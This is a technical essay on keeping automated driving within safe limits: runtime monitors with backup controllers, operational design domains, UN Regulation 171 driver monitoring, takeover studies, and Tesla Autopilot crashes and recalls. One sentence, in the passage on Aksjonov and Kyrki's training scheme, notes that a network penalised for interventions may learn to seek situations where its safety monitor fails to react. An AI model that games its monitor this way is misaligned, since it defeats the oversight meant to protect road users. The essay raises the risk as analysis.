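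Musau and colleagues did not verify their backup or calculate its recoverable set. Their monitor checked whether the AI's current command would lead to a collision within a second, but not whether the backup could still avoid one. They chose one second because the small car could stop within that time at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. On the stopping-distance figures used earlier, one second is barely enough for the campus shuttle at 20 km/h. It is too short at 30 km/h, when the shuttle travels 8.3 metres in a second but needs 10 metres to stop.

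In later runs, a much longer prediction eliminated all collisions but made the backup take over far more often. Uncertainty had a similar effect on how much of the time the network could drive. If the monitor's model of the car may be wrong by 20%, for instance, the monitor has to allow for a larger region of possible positions, and that region overlaps more obstacles. The last column is an estimate that assumes the network drives at 1 metre per second and the backup at its maximum of 0.3:

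| Uncertainty in the car model | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated from sensors | Average speed, position estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% | 0.84 m/s |
| 20% | 63% | 58% | 0.70 m/s |
| 30% | 45% | 42% | 0.59 m/s |
| 40% | 37% | 18% | 0.42 m/s |
| 45% | 38% | 2% | 0.31 m/s |

Even with a perfect model, the backup drove at least a fifth of the time. With 45% uncertainty in the model and an estimated position, the network was almost never in control, so including it made little difference.

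### Can the vehicle trust its monitor?

A limit that changes during operation depends on the measurement used to set it. If a car follows at 40 metres on an icy road because it has selected the micro-ODD for dry roads, it has about a seventeenth of the gap it needs. A fixed limit designed for ice would have kept it safe. If recognising ice takes a second neural network, that network is as hard to verify as the first. Koopman and colleagues add that a weather service becomes safety-critical as soon as a vehicle relies on it, and that the average grip over a kilometre of road may differ from the grip under each tyre.

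The racing experiments largely avoided this difficulty because Musau and colleagues assumed that the monitor had access to the other cars' positions and speeds. A car on a public road has to estimate them with its own sensors. If the network and the monitor share a camera that misses a cyclist, the network steers towards the cyclist and the monitor detects no problem.

Supporters can reply that a monitor often has an easier task than the AI. The laser scanner on the campus shuttle, for example, stops the shuttle for any solid object. A monitor may only need to detect that a radar has stopped sending data, and it can use separate sensors. Koopman and colleagues would create separate micro-ODDs only for conditions that the vehicle can reliably tell apart, and the vehicle might have to test its brakes from time to time to do so. If it can't tell two conditions apart, the stricter limit applies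 to both.

For hazards that sensors may miss, Koopman and colleagues would combine the readings with what is already known about the situation. A ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely to follow, and a bridge freezes before the road leading to it. They leave the mathematics to later work, but Bayes' rule shows the principle. Suppose an ice detector misses 5% of icy stretches and gives a false alarm on 2% of clear ones. If it gives no alarm, then:

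P(ice) afterwards = 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.98(1 − p))

where p is the probability of ice before the reading. On an ordinary cold road with p = 0.1%, the probability falls to about one in 20,000. On a bridge with p = 5%, it falls only to about one in 370. A manufacturer that permits the dry-road limit below one in 10,000 would let the car keep its speed on the road but make it slow down for the bridge, although the detector gave the same reading in both places. The method is only as good as the estimates of p, which need evidence of their own.

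### Caution and constant switching

A cautious monitor, like a model that declines uncertain cases, gains safety by using the AI less often, and in the racing results it sometimes hardly used the AI at all. The fair comparison is with an equally cautious fixed limit. If Musau and colleagues had permanently capped the car at the backup's 0.3 metres per second, it would have been slower than the switching car in every row of the table, though only slightly in the last. Better position measurements and a more accurate model of the car would widen the difference.

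Developers can also train the AI to need the backup less often. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, designed a learned controller for a car turning left across oncoming traffic, with rule-based emergency braking as the backup. During training, the network receives a penalty whenever the backup intervenes, so it can learn to time the turn to make emergency braking unnecessary. One risk is that the network may avoid some interventions by finding situations in which the monitor fails to react.

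Frequent changes of limit can be dangerous even if each one is justified. Brettin and colleagues describe a system that may operate only when its connection delay is at most 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that value, the system could enter and leave its ODD many times in quick succession. Drivers behind a car that repeatedly brakes and accelerates as a result would find it hard to predict, and a person repeatedly asked to take over would have little time to understand each situation.

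The usual way to prevent rapid switching is to tighten a limit at once but relax it slowly, as the racing car did with its 1.5-second wait. A road car might slow down when visibility drops below 100 metres and speed up only after it has stayed above 130 metres for a minute, so it would sometimes drive slowly when it didn't need to. The change to the stricter limit may still endanger others. The car with the failed radar could slow from 130 to 86 km/h at 1 m/s² instead of 3, which would give the traffic behind more time to slow down but would leave the car driving too fast for its remaining sensors for twelve seconds instead of four.

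A vehicle that can predict the change can avoid that choice by slowing down early, as Koopman and colleagues suggest for a bridge in near-freezing weather. A sudden component failure comes without warning, so the vehicle needs enough reserve in its sensors and following distance to get through the seconds before the new limit takes effect.

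## The case for a broad function supervised by a person

A car can rely on the person in the driver's seat as a backup if its driving system suddenly fails. On this basis, many carmakers argue that a function that works on almost every road under the driver's supervision serves people better than one that drives unsupervised on a few stretches of motorway. Mercedes-Benz has sold both kinds and says it came to "regret" rushing the unsupervised one, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

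The safety argument depends on controllability, meaning that a person can correct the AI's mistakes. While a Level 3 car drives itself, nobody has to watch the road, so the manufacturer must exclude from the ODD every condition that the AI handles badly. The ODD of a Level 2 car can include those conditions because the driver is there to intervene. UNECE applies this reasoning in UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems. UNECE accepts that a system may not always obey every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation.

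A supervising driver also helps with combinations of conditions that no ODD lists. Someone who sees a mattress sliding off a trailer can brake even if nobody listed that hazard in advance. The driver's weaknesses also differ from the network's, though fog and low sun affect both. No other restriction handles such a broad range of unforeseen situations while giving up so little coverage.

The case for a broad function supervised by a person depends on that person paying attention. By Becker and colleagues' ratings, a manufacturer that wrongly assumes the driver is engaged can set a hazard's integrity level two letters too low.

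### Door-to-door assistance in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced the first German approval for a system that assists the driver along a whole route, including on city streets. Selected drivers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to get it by the end of the year, and the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*. After the driver starts navigation and presses a button on the steering wheel, the car changes lanes, turns at junctions, and stops and moves off at traffic lights. Mercedes-Benz says the system's equipment includes ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors.

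The American version has two levels of supervision. In cities, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. On approved highways, they may take their hands off at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) while the car overtakes slower traffic and takes exits, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

Bierenkoven tried the system on a 45-minute loop through San Francisco with a company engineer in the passenger seat. It handled a double-parked truck and oncoming traffic, and a scooter rider who darted in front of the car at a junction. Bierenkoven had to take over once, at roadworks by a four-way stop. A single demonstration can't establish an error rate, but it does show how the driver's job has changed: Bierenkoven describes it as monitoring the system rather than driving.

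Other manufacturers are taking the same approach. Tesla had early approvals for its supervised system in the Netherlands and Lithuania, and BMW planned an urban system for Germany by the end of 2026, according to World Auto Forum's *Mercedes targets year-end Germany rollout for urban assisted driving*. EU member states may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

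### What Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 requires everything the system does to remain controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time, even when a component fails. Manufacturers choose how to meet this requirement, and the regulation's suggestions include limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in its lane and monitoring the driver. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off.

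The regulation keeps the 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration described earlier, but lets cars and vans exceed it if the vehicle shows the driver what is coming, stays within the speed limit it has detected, and is not warning the driver about inattention. An attentive driver can therefore partly replace a fixed limit.

To check for attention, the car must track the driver's hands and eyes. These are the latest permitted times in the original 2024 version for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, with the distance travelled by then:

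| Latest response by the car | Time since looking away | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 70 m | 180 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 110 m | 290 m |
| Instruction to take control at once | 13 s | 180 m | 470 m |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 18 s | 250 m | 650 m |

The warnings limit how long a driver can stay inattentive, but they come too late for the driver to correct an error that occurs before they sound. On the earlier figures, a wrong steering command at the permitted limits brings a car to the edge of its lane in about one second. A driver who looked away just before the command would not yet have been warned. The limits on steering therefore matter even with perfect monitoring.

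A determined driver might also pass the camera's checks without paying much attention. The car may count a driver as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds of looking at the road, although manufacturers must have a strategy against repeated short glances away. If the car has to start a safe stop more than once because the driver doesn't respond, the system must disable itself until the car is next started.

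Regulators have since widened what these systems may do. The original text required the driver to command or confirm each manoeuvre and deferred rules for hands-off driving. A first set of amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2024), allowed manoeuvres that the system starts itself and driving without requests to hold the wheel. The next set, adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond highways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), this set also strengthens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events. A further proposal, due for a vote in November 2026, would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads.

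GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that in January 2026 China's delegate asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked much the same. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to repair safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments came so often, but it doesn't answer the question. The chair of the parent working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway also had reservations about combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres, which it thought might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

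### How quickly people take over

Most takeover experiments put volunteers in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself for a while and then sound a request to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, did this with 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Nothing dangerous was happening, so the drivers could choose when to take over. They typically took about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The spread matters more for safety, and even without reading, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

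People respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave distracted simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane. Drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally responded worse, braking more and checking less carefully for other traffic before changing lanes. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of haste, and measuring only time can make a poor response look like a good one.

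Drivers take longer to regain steady control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane after automation switched off. This held whether it switched off at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for too long.

Level 3 rules allow for some of this delay. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that signals the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop if the driver never responds. At 60 km/h the car covers about 170 metres in those ten seconds.

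Ten seconds' notice would have been enough for a typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest, and drivers needed much longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily. Level 3 can accommodate the slowest drivers because the car can stop by itself. A Level 2 driver has no guaranteed notice, because a system that misreads a lane marking does not detect its error.

Takeover experiments that warn the driver therefore make Level 2 supervision look easier than it is in one respect, but they also make it look harder in another, because a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and perhaps holding the wheel.

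### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this kind of supervision on a closed track. Volunteers supervised a highly reliable driving system for 30 minutes. Then the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the system did not respond. Reminders during the drive had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

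Some of the drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Victor and colleagues conclude that attention depends partly on expectation. After the system had gone half an hour without a mistake, many drivers saw the object but assumed the car would respond to it.

With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%, and that whole range falls in class C3. The manoeuvre was difficult, so the result can't be applied to a gentle drift between lane markings. But it does undermine any C1 rating based only on the driver looking ahead with both hands on the wheel.

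Regulation 171 warns that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. It also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere. This is ETSC's main objection to the new amendments in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The group argues that a driver looking at the road may still lack the awareness needed to prevent a crash, and that people are notoriously ill-suited to passive supervision.

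### Misuse that causes no error

ISO 21448 distinguishes direct misuse, which can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes the consequences harder to avoid. Switching on a motorway function in a village is direct misuse, because the village may contain conditions the network cannot handle. Falling asleep on the motorway is indirect misuse, and a clearer case than daydreaming. The network loses the lane markings no more often while the driver sleeps, but nobody is awake to correct the car when that happens.

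The effect can be written as one more factor in the earlier formula:

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(misbehaviour, given the situation) × P(nobody avoids the harm)

Suppose attentive drivers fail to correct 1% of a system's errors, which just qualifies for C1. If drivers are asleep 1% of the time and correct nothing while they sleep, the share of errors that go uncorrected rises to 0.99 × 1% + 1% × 100%, or about 2%. This roughly doubles the harm and moves the hazard into C2, although the network performs exactly as it did in testing.

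Driver monitoring is meant to prevent this, but for years much of it was weak. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of the safeguards on partial driving automation in March 2024. It checked, among other things, whether a system detected that the driver had looked away or let go of the wheel, how quickly its warnings escalated, and what it did if the driver ignored them. The IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

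Another IIHS study, published in September 2024, followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it and received 3,858 warnings about attention. Most responded quickly enough to stop the warnings escalating. But over time they looked away, did other things or took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning, apparently because they had learned how much inattention the system allowed. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car sensed only steering force and the driver wasn't applying enough.

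Defenders of supervision can fairly object that this monitoring measured the wrong thing. Regulation 171 requires eye tracking, and suitable cameras are now common. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). A camera would detect a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, but it would not have detected the 21 drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment, because they were looking in the right direction.

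### Supervising from a distance

A vehicle with nobody at the wheel can have a human supervisor elsewhere. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, distinguish two roles for this person. A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes over a mobile connection. A remote assistant only advises the automated system, for example by marking a route around roadworks, and the system carries out the advice. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox use remote assistance.

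Only a remote driver can add much controllability. Hans and Walter argue that a remote assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped, so the automated system must already have recognised the problem and handled the dangerous part itself. The assistant can then get the stranded vehicle moving again, which helps the operator and the traffic behind it, but can't catch an error the system didn't notice. A remote driver can take over a moving vehicle, and Hans and Walter expect people to handle temporary road layouts better than current automation does. Their comparison is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving.

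Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, analysed the performance of 14 trained remote drivers who covered 24,221.5 km in Las Vegas with Vay's equipment. They drove in daylight, without rain or snow, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h). The vehicles recorded harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s² or sideways acceleration above 2.9 m/s².

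The remote drivers' control improved with practice. Harsh events became less frequent over roughly the first 600 km, then levelled off or rose slightly. Average speed, including stops, rose mainly in the first 300 km and settled at about 21 to 25 km/h. The group was small and the confidence intervals were wide, so these distances are only a rough guide to how much practice a new remote driver needs.

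Hans and colleagues also compared two kinds of training. Drivers who had studied each section of the area in detail braked less often, and a little more gently, than those trained on typical scenarios. However, drivers with more than 500 km of experience drove 77% of the distance in the first group and only 9% in the second, so experience alone could explain the difference in braking.

The driving in Las Vegas is therefore evidence that people can learn to drive a car smoothly through screens on slow, dry streets. It is weak evidence about supervision, because the drivers controlled the car the whole time instead of watching an automated system. A remote supervisor who has to catch sudden errors is prone to the same lapses of attention as a driver in the car, and must also deal with a transmission delay. At 56 km/h, a delay of a quarter of a second means the car travels nearly four metres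 further before any response can begin. The supervisor would also have to watch one vehicle continuously, which removes most of the labour saving expected from a driverless vehicle.

### When the AI rarely makes mistakes

Bierenkoven took over once in 45 minutes. A driver who has to do that on most trips gets regular practice and has a reason to watch. If the system improves until it needs help once in 45 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day intervenes about every six weeks. If it needs help only once in 4,500 hours, most owners will sell the car without ever needing to intervene.

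The driver then loses practice and vigilance, like the nurse who checks the sedative doses of an increasingly accurate network. The C class that engineers assumed at design, perhaps from tests with alert volunteers in their first hour with the system, may not hold after a year of ownership. Some invented error rates show how much this could matter. The 28% comes from Victor and colleagues' experiment, where the conflict was unusually hard:

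| Errors that need the driver, per 100,000 hours | Share the driver fails to correct | Class | Harmful errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | C1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | C2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 28% | C3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 28% | C3 | 0.28 |

The third row is worse than the first only because the driver's failure rate has risen more than tenfold. Starting from 1%, that rate can rise at most a hundredfold, so a network that makes fewer than a hundredth of the errors is safer than the supervised original even if the driver never intervenes. The danger is in the range before that point, where the AI drives well enough that the driver stops paying attention but still needs the driver's help. Door-to-door systems that still need help at roadworks seem to be in that range.

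Carmakers reply that they can design the system to keep drivers attentive. Escalating warnings bring back a driver whose attention has drifted, and the threat of a lockout gives repeatedly inattentive drivers a reason to change. Small tasks can keep the driver involved between warnings. On the test drive in San Francisco, a gentle nudge on the wheel moved the car away from the oncoming lane without turning the system off. In BMW's system, the driver confirms a suggested lane change by glancing at the wing mirror, which a careful driver would do anyway (BMW Group, 2025).

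This addresses drowsiness and distraction well. Victor and colleagues themselves found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. It addresses misplaced trust less well, because a driver who expects the car to brake can still pass every camera check. The amended rules also remove some of the involvement that carmakers can point to, since a driver no longer has to glance in the mirror once the car may overtake without the driver's approval.

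Existing experiments are too small and too short to settle the dispute. An experimenter would need to test 299 drivers without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers avoid the harm, as C1 requires. Victor and colleagues tested 76 drivers, too few to demonstrate C1 even if all of them had stopped in time. A staged emergency also surprises each volunteer only once, and few experimenters can wait a year between the first drive and the test.

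Cars on the road could supply the numbers. Suppose that 10,000 cars each use the system for 300 hours a year, and that the system makes one error that the driver must correct every 500 hours of use. That gives 6,000 such errors a year, enough to compare new owners with experienced ones, and drivers who intervened recently with those who last did so months ago. The manufacturer would have to record drivers' corrections as well as crashes. Regulation 171 defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision in which someone needs medical help or a device such as an airbag deploys, so reports of these occurrences leave out the many collisions that drivers prevented.

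Analysts would also have to replay each intervention in simulation, because drivers often brake when the car would have managed without them. Counting those cases as rescues would make supervision look better than it is. To test the safeguards, a manufacturer could randomly assign stricter monitoring to half of the fleet and compare the share of uncorrected errors in each half after six or twelve months. If that share stays within the C class assumed at design, the carmakers are right that a person can supply the control. If it rises with each uneventful month, the hazard needs a higher C class, and the manufacturer must add other safeguards or narrow the conditions in which the function may run.

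## Whether the AI stays within its permitted conditions

Narrowing the conditions in which a function may run reduces exposure only if the function stops running when those conditions end. In a car, the system has to prevent the driver from switching the function on in the wrong place, and detect when the car leaves the permitted conditions during a trip. Engineers who rely on such limits expect modern cars to do both well enough. Sceptics expect so much use outside the permitted conditions that the safety argument has to depend on something else, usually the driver.

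### How much a leak matters

Suppose a motorway function causes harm once in 10 million km inside its operational design domain (ODD) and once in 100,000 km outside it, and that 5% of the driving for which people want to use it is outside. These figures are invented. If a limit stops a share e of the outside driving, then:

risk per km of demand = 0.95 × r(inside) + 0.05 × (1 − e) × r(outside)

Demand means every kilometre on which drivers would like to use the function, including those where the limit blocks it. The formula leaves out any harm on the blocked kilometres, which people usually drive by hand.

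| Outside driving that the limit stops | Harm inside, per 10 million km | Harm from the leak | Total | Share due to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 5.00 | 5.95 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.45 | 72% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 34% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 5% |
| All | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |

A limit that prevents 90% of driving outside the permitted conditions removes about three quarters of the risk, so it is well worth having even though enforcement is imperfect. But the outside driving that still occurs accounts for about a third of the remaining risk, which an engineer who assumed perfect enforcement would miss. Reducing the time outside from 5% to about 0.5% lowers the exposure class from E3 to E2, which lowers the integrity level by one letter. The same engineer would have wrongly rated the exposure E0.

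The leaked kilometres may also be more dangerous than average outside driving. If glare blinds both the camera that steers the car and the software that should detect glare, the limit fails where the function is most dangerous. If the leaked kilometres are three times as dangerous as other outside driving, the total in the 90% row rises from 1.45 to 2.45. They could also be less dangerous than average, because a detector is more likely to miss light fog than dense fog.

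### A limit in the owner's manual

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of a limit that the manufacturer stated but the system largely did not enforce. On 7 May 2016, a Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, found that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the car's driver had relied too much on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

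The manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The highway near Williston had ordinary junctions, and Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. Tesla's software restricted Autopilot by seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not by type of road. It could have done so, because the car already used satellite positioning, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the type of road, as the NTSB pointed out in 2017. The board recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify this.

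After the crash, Tesla changed how soon the car warned a driver who let go of the wheel, based on the type of road. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

What the driver in Williston did counts as direct misuse under ISO 21448, because it can itself help to trigger hazardous behaviour. One of ISO's examples of direct misuse is a driver who activates a system outside the ODD given in the user manual, whether or not the car has a location system to prevent it. The developer has to analyse any misuse they can reasonably foresee and reduce the risk, because ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition, like a misleading road sign. ISO excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, but it also notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system. A developer can easily foresee that a driver might try a motorway function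 on a quiet highway because it worked well on the motorway.

Five of the six manufacturers that received the NTSB's recommendation replied by describing the steps they were taking. Tesla did not reply formally, but NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) records the position the company gave during a later investigation. Tesla argued that ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it, and that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on both divided and undivided roads.

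In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in a fatal crash much like the one in Williston. More than 34 side roads and driveways joined that highway within five miles. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had created a system "designed to fail" by relying on drivers to always pay attention and to know where they should use it. It also criticised NHTSA, which had replied that it did not plan to check limits on where such systems can be used in advance, but would act if it found a defect.

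### The recall and what followed

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. By June 2022 it had enough detail to assess 106 crashes. In about a quarter of them, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the main factor appeared to be use in conditions the owner's manual warned about, such as certain types of road, or rain, snow and ice. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately.

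NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed the investigation with a larger set. Of 956 reported crashes, investigators set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
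| Left the road in low traction, such as on a wet surface | 145 | 31% |
| Left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 24% |

The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It blamed controls on use that were too weak for a system with enough authority over the car to make drivers trust it.

By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars. In its filing of 12 December 2023, it accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it sent out a software update. Teslarati quotes the remedy as covering use of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, "outside controlled access highways", and the eventual suspension of drivers who repeatedly fail to take responsibility. This wording implies that drivers could still use Autosteer on other roads. The recall therefore strengthened supervision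 but left the limit on road type largely as advice.

On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to examine whether the recall had worked. It listed 20 crashes that had happened since the recall, none with a recorded injury. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

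A strict location limit would probably have prevented the crashes in Williston and Delray Beach, using equipment the cars already had. This is a strong argument for enforcement. Tesla's reply is weak for these two crashes because it depends on an attentive driver, and neither driver was attentive.

Tesla's position looks better in light of the wider record. All 16 of the crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles that NHTSA examined in 2022 happened on controlled-access highways, where the manual allowed Autopilot, so a location limit would have stopped none of them. It would not have kept Autopilot off a wet motorway either. A driver can also judge things that a map doesn't contain, such as whether an undivided road is empty and straight. The door-to-door systems now reaching the market are designed for nearly every road, which leaves few roads to exclude. The remaining limits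 concern visibility and grip, which the car has to sense.

### How a car can tell that it has left its domain

Location is the easiest condition to enforce. The car takes its position from satellites, matches it to a road on the map, and looks up whether that road has a central divider, junctions or traffic lights. Because the map covers road that is not yet in view, the car can also detect the boundary before reaching it. If the motorway ends in 2 km, a car travelling at 130 km/h has 55 seconds to hand over control or take an exit. The car has to keep checking throughout the trip, because a driver can switch the function on where it is permitted and then follow the road out of the domain.

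The method fails when the map is out of date or when the car mistakes one road for another close by. Qualcomm engineers give the example of a road beside a motorway. The car can also check the map against its cameras, for instance by looking for a central barrier, and keep the function off if the two don't match. The function would then start in the wrong place only if both checks were wrong in the same way.

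Weather has no fixed boundary. A car can measure rain with a windscreen sensor and estimate fog from how far ahead its camera can detect lane markings. But the rain sensor only measures conditions at the car, and the fog estimate relies on the same camera as the function it is meant to check. If low sun washes out the image, the software may classify the road as empty instead of detecting that the image is unusable.

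An investigation of Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), shows how such a detector can fail on public roads. FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA then opened a more thorough investigation covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to its opening notice (NHTSA, 2026).

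Investigators can't calculate a detection rate from nine crashes. They learn about the misses that ended in a collision, but not about when the software recognised glare and warned the driver in time, or warned about glare that wasn't there.

Engineers would also like to detect conditions that nobody listed. The obvious signal is the network's own confidence, but as Mohseni and colleagues point out, it doesn't reliably show when the network is wrong. A separate detector can compare each new input with the training data. In one common design, the network reduces an image to a list of numbers called features, and the detector measures how far these lie from the features of familiar images:

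raise an alarm if distance(new features, familiar features) > t

The threshold t sets the balance between misses and false alarms. The familiar images also differ from one another, so some lie far from the centre, and a low threshold will reject them. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the distance scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of unfamiliar images follow the same curve shifted upwards:

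| False alarms on familiar images | Detected, if shifted by 1 | Detected, if shifted by 3 | Detected, if shifted by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 46% | 97% |

A road buried in snow might be in the last column, while roadworks where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones might be in the first, because most of the image looks like any other motorway. The image gives the detector little evidence that anything is unusual, yet the crossed lines may be enough to send the car along the wrong one. Detectors of this kind are therefore much better at catching strange scenes than nearly ordinary ones, and a test that uses only strange scenes will overstate how well they work.

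Even a low false-alarm rate per image can produce frequent alarms. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. The car could respond only to alarms that last two seconds, but at 110 km/h it travels 61 metres in that time. Waiting also filters out fewer false alarms than one might expect, because consecutive images are nearly the same and a mistake in one tends to recur in the next.

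When a car rarely leaves its permitted conditions, most of the alarms from a detector can be false. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the kilometres driven outside those conditions and wrongly flags 1% of those driven inside. If 5% of kilometres are outside, 83% of its alarms are correct. If limiting where the car can drive cuts that share to 0.5%, only 31% are correct. A driver who gets about two false warnings for every real one may start to ignore them all, and in a driverless car each false alarm could mean an unnecessary stop. A more effective location limit therefore makes the detector's interruptions harder to justify.

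### When the conditions change during a trip

A car can leave its operational design domain (ODD) without any misuse by the driver. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, a cloudburst on a permitted road puts the car outside it, and every available response carries some risk.

A car can leave its ODD before the user has had time to take over. Suppose a Level 3 car whose ODD excludes fog is travelling at 110 km/h when it recognises a fog bank 100 metres ahead. It reaches the fog in just over three seconds. If the user has ten seconds to take over, the car may have to drive about 200 metres in fog. The designers must therefore make the car able to cope with fog for those seconds, even though it is not meant to be used in fog.

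At Level 2 the driver is already supposed to be in charge, but still needs to know when the system can no longer detect its surroundings. That warning can come too late to help. In the 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, though, the scene would have been visible to the driver for about eight seconds.

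Short exits also add up. If a car meets ten sudden showers in 1,000 km and takes half a kilometre to respond to each, it drives 5 km, or 0.5% of the distance, outside the domain. That is as large as the whole leak in the 90% row of the first table, even though no driver did anything wrong.

Stopping at once would close this gap, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal American crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so there is no public evidence that the cars stopped because they had left their domain. The crashes still show why a developer can't treat every stop as safe. When Tesla's 2016 Autopilot classified a driver as incapacitated, it stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.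 The NTSB expected more advanced systems to leave the lane first.

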